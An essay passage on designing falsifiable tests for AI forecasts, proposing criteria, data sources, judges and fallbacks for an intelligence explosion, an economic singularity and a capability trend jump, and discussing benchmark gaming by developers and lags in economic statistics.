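Once a test becomes well known, developers work on passing it. Five weeks before Astra's release, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed how much an existing model gained from different software. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports an even larger gain for Anthropic's Opus 5, from 30.16 to 99.95 per cent, though the vendor is describing its own product. This work isn't necessarily wrong, since better software can make a system more useful, but a forecaster who watches only the score can't tell whether the model or the software around it improved.

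Evaluators can make a test harder to practise for by keeping the tasks secret, writing new ones for each round and covering several fields. Outsiders then have to trust that the tasks are fair, which is easier if a judge from each side has seen them.

Economic statistics are harder to game, but they arrive late. American officials first reported 584,000 new jobs for 2025 and later cut the figure to 181,000. Ordinary booms can also look like the start of a larger change. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics revisited* finds that between 2002 and 2024, the American economy grew by more than 3.5 per cent only in 2004, early in a housing bubble, and in 2021, after the pandemic recession.

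New technology also takes time to spread. According to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, generative AI was involved in 5.7 per cent of working hours in mid-2025. Even if it had doubled what people produced in all those hours, total output would have risen once, by less than 6 per cent. We can therefore infer little about what AI systems can do from weak growth at that stage. If an intelligence explosion took a few months, it might be over before the national accounts for its first quarter were final.

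A definition can deal with this by using the Stanford indicators only as warning signs that prompt closer study, and a slower, stricter test to determine who was right.

### Three complete tests

The following tests are examples for the two sides to argue over, not established standards. In each test, an advocate predicts that the event will happen.

| | Intelligence explosion | Economic singularity | Trend jump |
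|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | The 50 per cent time horizon of AI systems, in hours | World output, adjusted for inflation and for price differences between countries | The record score on the Epoch Capabilities Index |
| Source | An outside evaluator with unpublished tasks and access to the developer's records | The World Bank, in the edition current two years after the last year counted | Epoch AI's published scores |
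| Threshold | Three doublings in a row, each quicker than the last, while AI systems do all the research with a fixed amount of computing power. The last system also solves nine of ten sealed research problems that expert teams failed to solve in a year | Output doubles within four years, starting from a record level | One new model raises the record by at least 100 points, about ten years' progress at the rate between GPT-4 and GPT-5 |
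| Window | 2027 to 2035 | 2027 to 2040 | 2027 to 2030 |
| Judge | One person from each side and a third whom those two choose | A statistician whom both sides choose | A statistician whom both sides choose |
| If the data end | The judges appoint a new evaluator before seeing its results. If a war or a ban stops the research for two years, the test is void | The International Monetary Fund's figures count instead. If those end too, the test is void | Epoch AI or the judge rescores the old models on the new index. If that is impossible, the test is void |
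| Counts against the forecast | The window closes without all of this | No such doubling by the end of 2040 | No such model by the end of 2030 |

All three windows begin in 2027, so the latest data can show only how far away each threshold is.

By this test, no intelligence explosion is happening. METR found in October 2026 that people still directed the research at Anthropic, and the company kept adding computing power. No one could currently check the doublings either, because METR's tasks don't give reliable results beyond about 16 hours.

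An advocate would object to the fixed computing power, because AI systems that designed better chips and ran the factories might improve explosively and still fail the test. A single employee who approved experiments for safety reasons could also prevent a pass, since AI systems would no longer be doing "all the research". A critic would say that three doublings are too few, because if doubling times varied at random, any three would come in descending order one time in six. The critic would also suspect that developers had trained their systems on software tasks similar to those in the test.

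*The economic singularity* is much further from its threshold. At the recent growth rate of about 3 per cent a year, world output rises by 13 per cent in four years, but the test requires a rise of 100 per cent in that time.

Yudkowsky would object that the catastrophe he expects would come first. He is right, but that means he is forecasting something other than an economic singularity and shouldn't accept this test for it. Both sides should worry about how statisticians adjust for prices. Suppose that half of all spending goes on things that become a thousand times cheaper, while other prices and total spending stay the same. If statisticians price a fixed basket of goods, the basket costs about half as much as before and output appears to double. If they average the price changes geometrically, output appears to rise about 32-fold. A critic could dismiss the second figure as an accounting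 effect, and an advocate could say that the first greatly understates the change. The two sides have to choose the method in advance, and the World Bank's current method is a reasonable choice because neither side invented it.

*The trend jump* hasn't occurred either. A single model would have to add more than twice the 41 points that the index gained in the three and a half years between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra.

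An advocate might call this test impossible to pass, because the index depends on existing benchmarks and may be unable to measure a 100-point jump from one model to the next. A critic might reply that even a model that much better could leave daily life unchanged. Both could accept it as a test of sudden progress, in the sense AI Impacts uses, but neither should treat the result as settling the whole question of the singularity.

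### Revising the explosion test

The objections to the first test are specific enough to repair. A revised version could read as follows:

> Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2035, the 50 per cent time horizon will double five times in a row, each time more quickly than the last, starting from a system that the judges named in advance. AI systems will propose, design and interpret all the experiments, though people may forbid any experiment for safety reasons. Computing power must not grow faster in percentage terms than it did on average from 2020 to 2025, unless AI systems designed and built the additional machines. The evaluator will use newly written tasks from at least three fields, one of them outside software. The last system will solve nine of ten sealed research problems that expert teams failed to solve in a year.

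The rules about the judges, the fallback and the result that counts against the forecast stay the same.

The test gives the advocate room for safety checks, ordinary growth in computing and an explosion that includes factories. It also addresses the critic's concern by making a lucky result much less likely, since five doubling times have only a 1 in 120 chance of falling in descending order at random. Naming the starting system in advance stops a developer from searching its records for the most favorable run.

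The revised test is expensive. Doubling 16 hours five times gives tasks of 512 hours, about three months of full-time work, and the evaluator has to time human experts on them. A hundred such tasks with three experts each would mean paying 300 people for three months. If nobody funds this, the two sides can use fewer tasks, but they should first agree on how much uncertainty they will accept, because otherwise the loser will blame the sample.
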